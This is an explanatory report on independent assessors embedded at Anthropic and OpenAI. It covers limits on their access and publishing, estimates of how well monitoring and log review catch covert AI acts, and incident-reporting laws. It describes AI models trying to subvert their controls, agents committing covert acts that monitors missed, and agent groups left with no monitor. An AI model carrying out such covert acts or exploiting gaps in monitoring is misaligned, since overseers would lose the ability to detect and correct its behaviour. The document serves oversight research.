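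In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

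| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and how well monitors work |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training |

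The scope of METR's task at OpenAI includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Finding such gaps is probably the most useful thing assessors can do. If they instead read a random 1% of the 10 million monthly sessions and recognised half of the covert acts in them, the chance of discovery per act would rise from 1% to about 1.5%, and the average number of acts before discovery would fall from 100 to 67. METR's Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that rate the reading would cost $30 million a month. By comparison, assessors might need only one conversation with the right engineer to discover that a whole group of agents had no monitor.

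Restrictions on whom assessors can talk to are therefore important. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots". She said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

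Assessors' freedom to publish is also limited. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's White (2026) accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

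In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to the companies it assesses. METR itself discloses those ties. They might make assessors slower to publish an embarrassing finding, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the company from learning about the finding and acting on it.

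Nobody yet knows how much embedded assessors raise the odds of discovering covert activity. METR's assessment at Anthropic concerned how far AI is speeding up research. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one, also at OpenAI. Both began too recently to have results.

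Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident, which its own search had missed, while assembling material to share with METR. This single case suggests that preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in an internal search.

### Reporting laws and old logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither duty applies until somebody has discovered an incident, so these laws do little directly to expose a first incident. They could help expose others, because a report from one company can prompt another to look. That happened without a legal duty in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its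 own records.

Faster reporting could also reduce harm elsewhere. If a second company's agents were committing 1,000 similar acts a month, a warning after three days instead of 15 would prevent about 400 of them, provided the authorities passed it on and the company acted at once. There is no evidence yet on whether either law has this effect. Public questions may also pressure companies to keep looking. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether there were any incidents besides the three found in 141,006 runs, and there were.

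Re-examining old logs has the clearest track record of the three measures, since it uncovered all four of Anthropic's incidents. A second search with a better monitor might even reveal acts that the first could not detect.

EleutherAI also recommends preserving old audits and the settings in which developers used each model, so that researchers can run new audits on old models and old audits on new ones. The results would come too late to prevent harm caused by a single act, but they would give overseers their first direct measurements of how much the earlier checks had missed.
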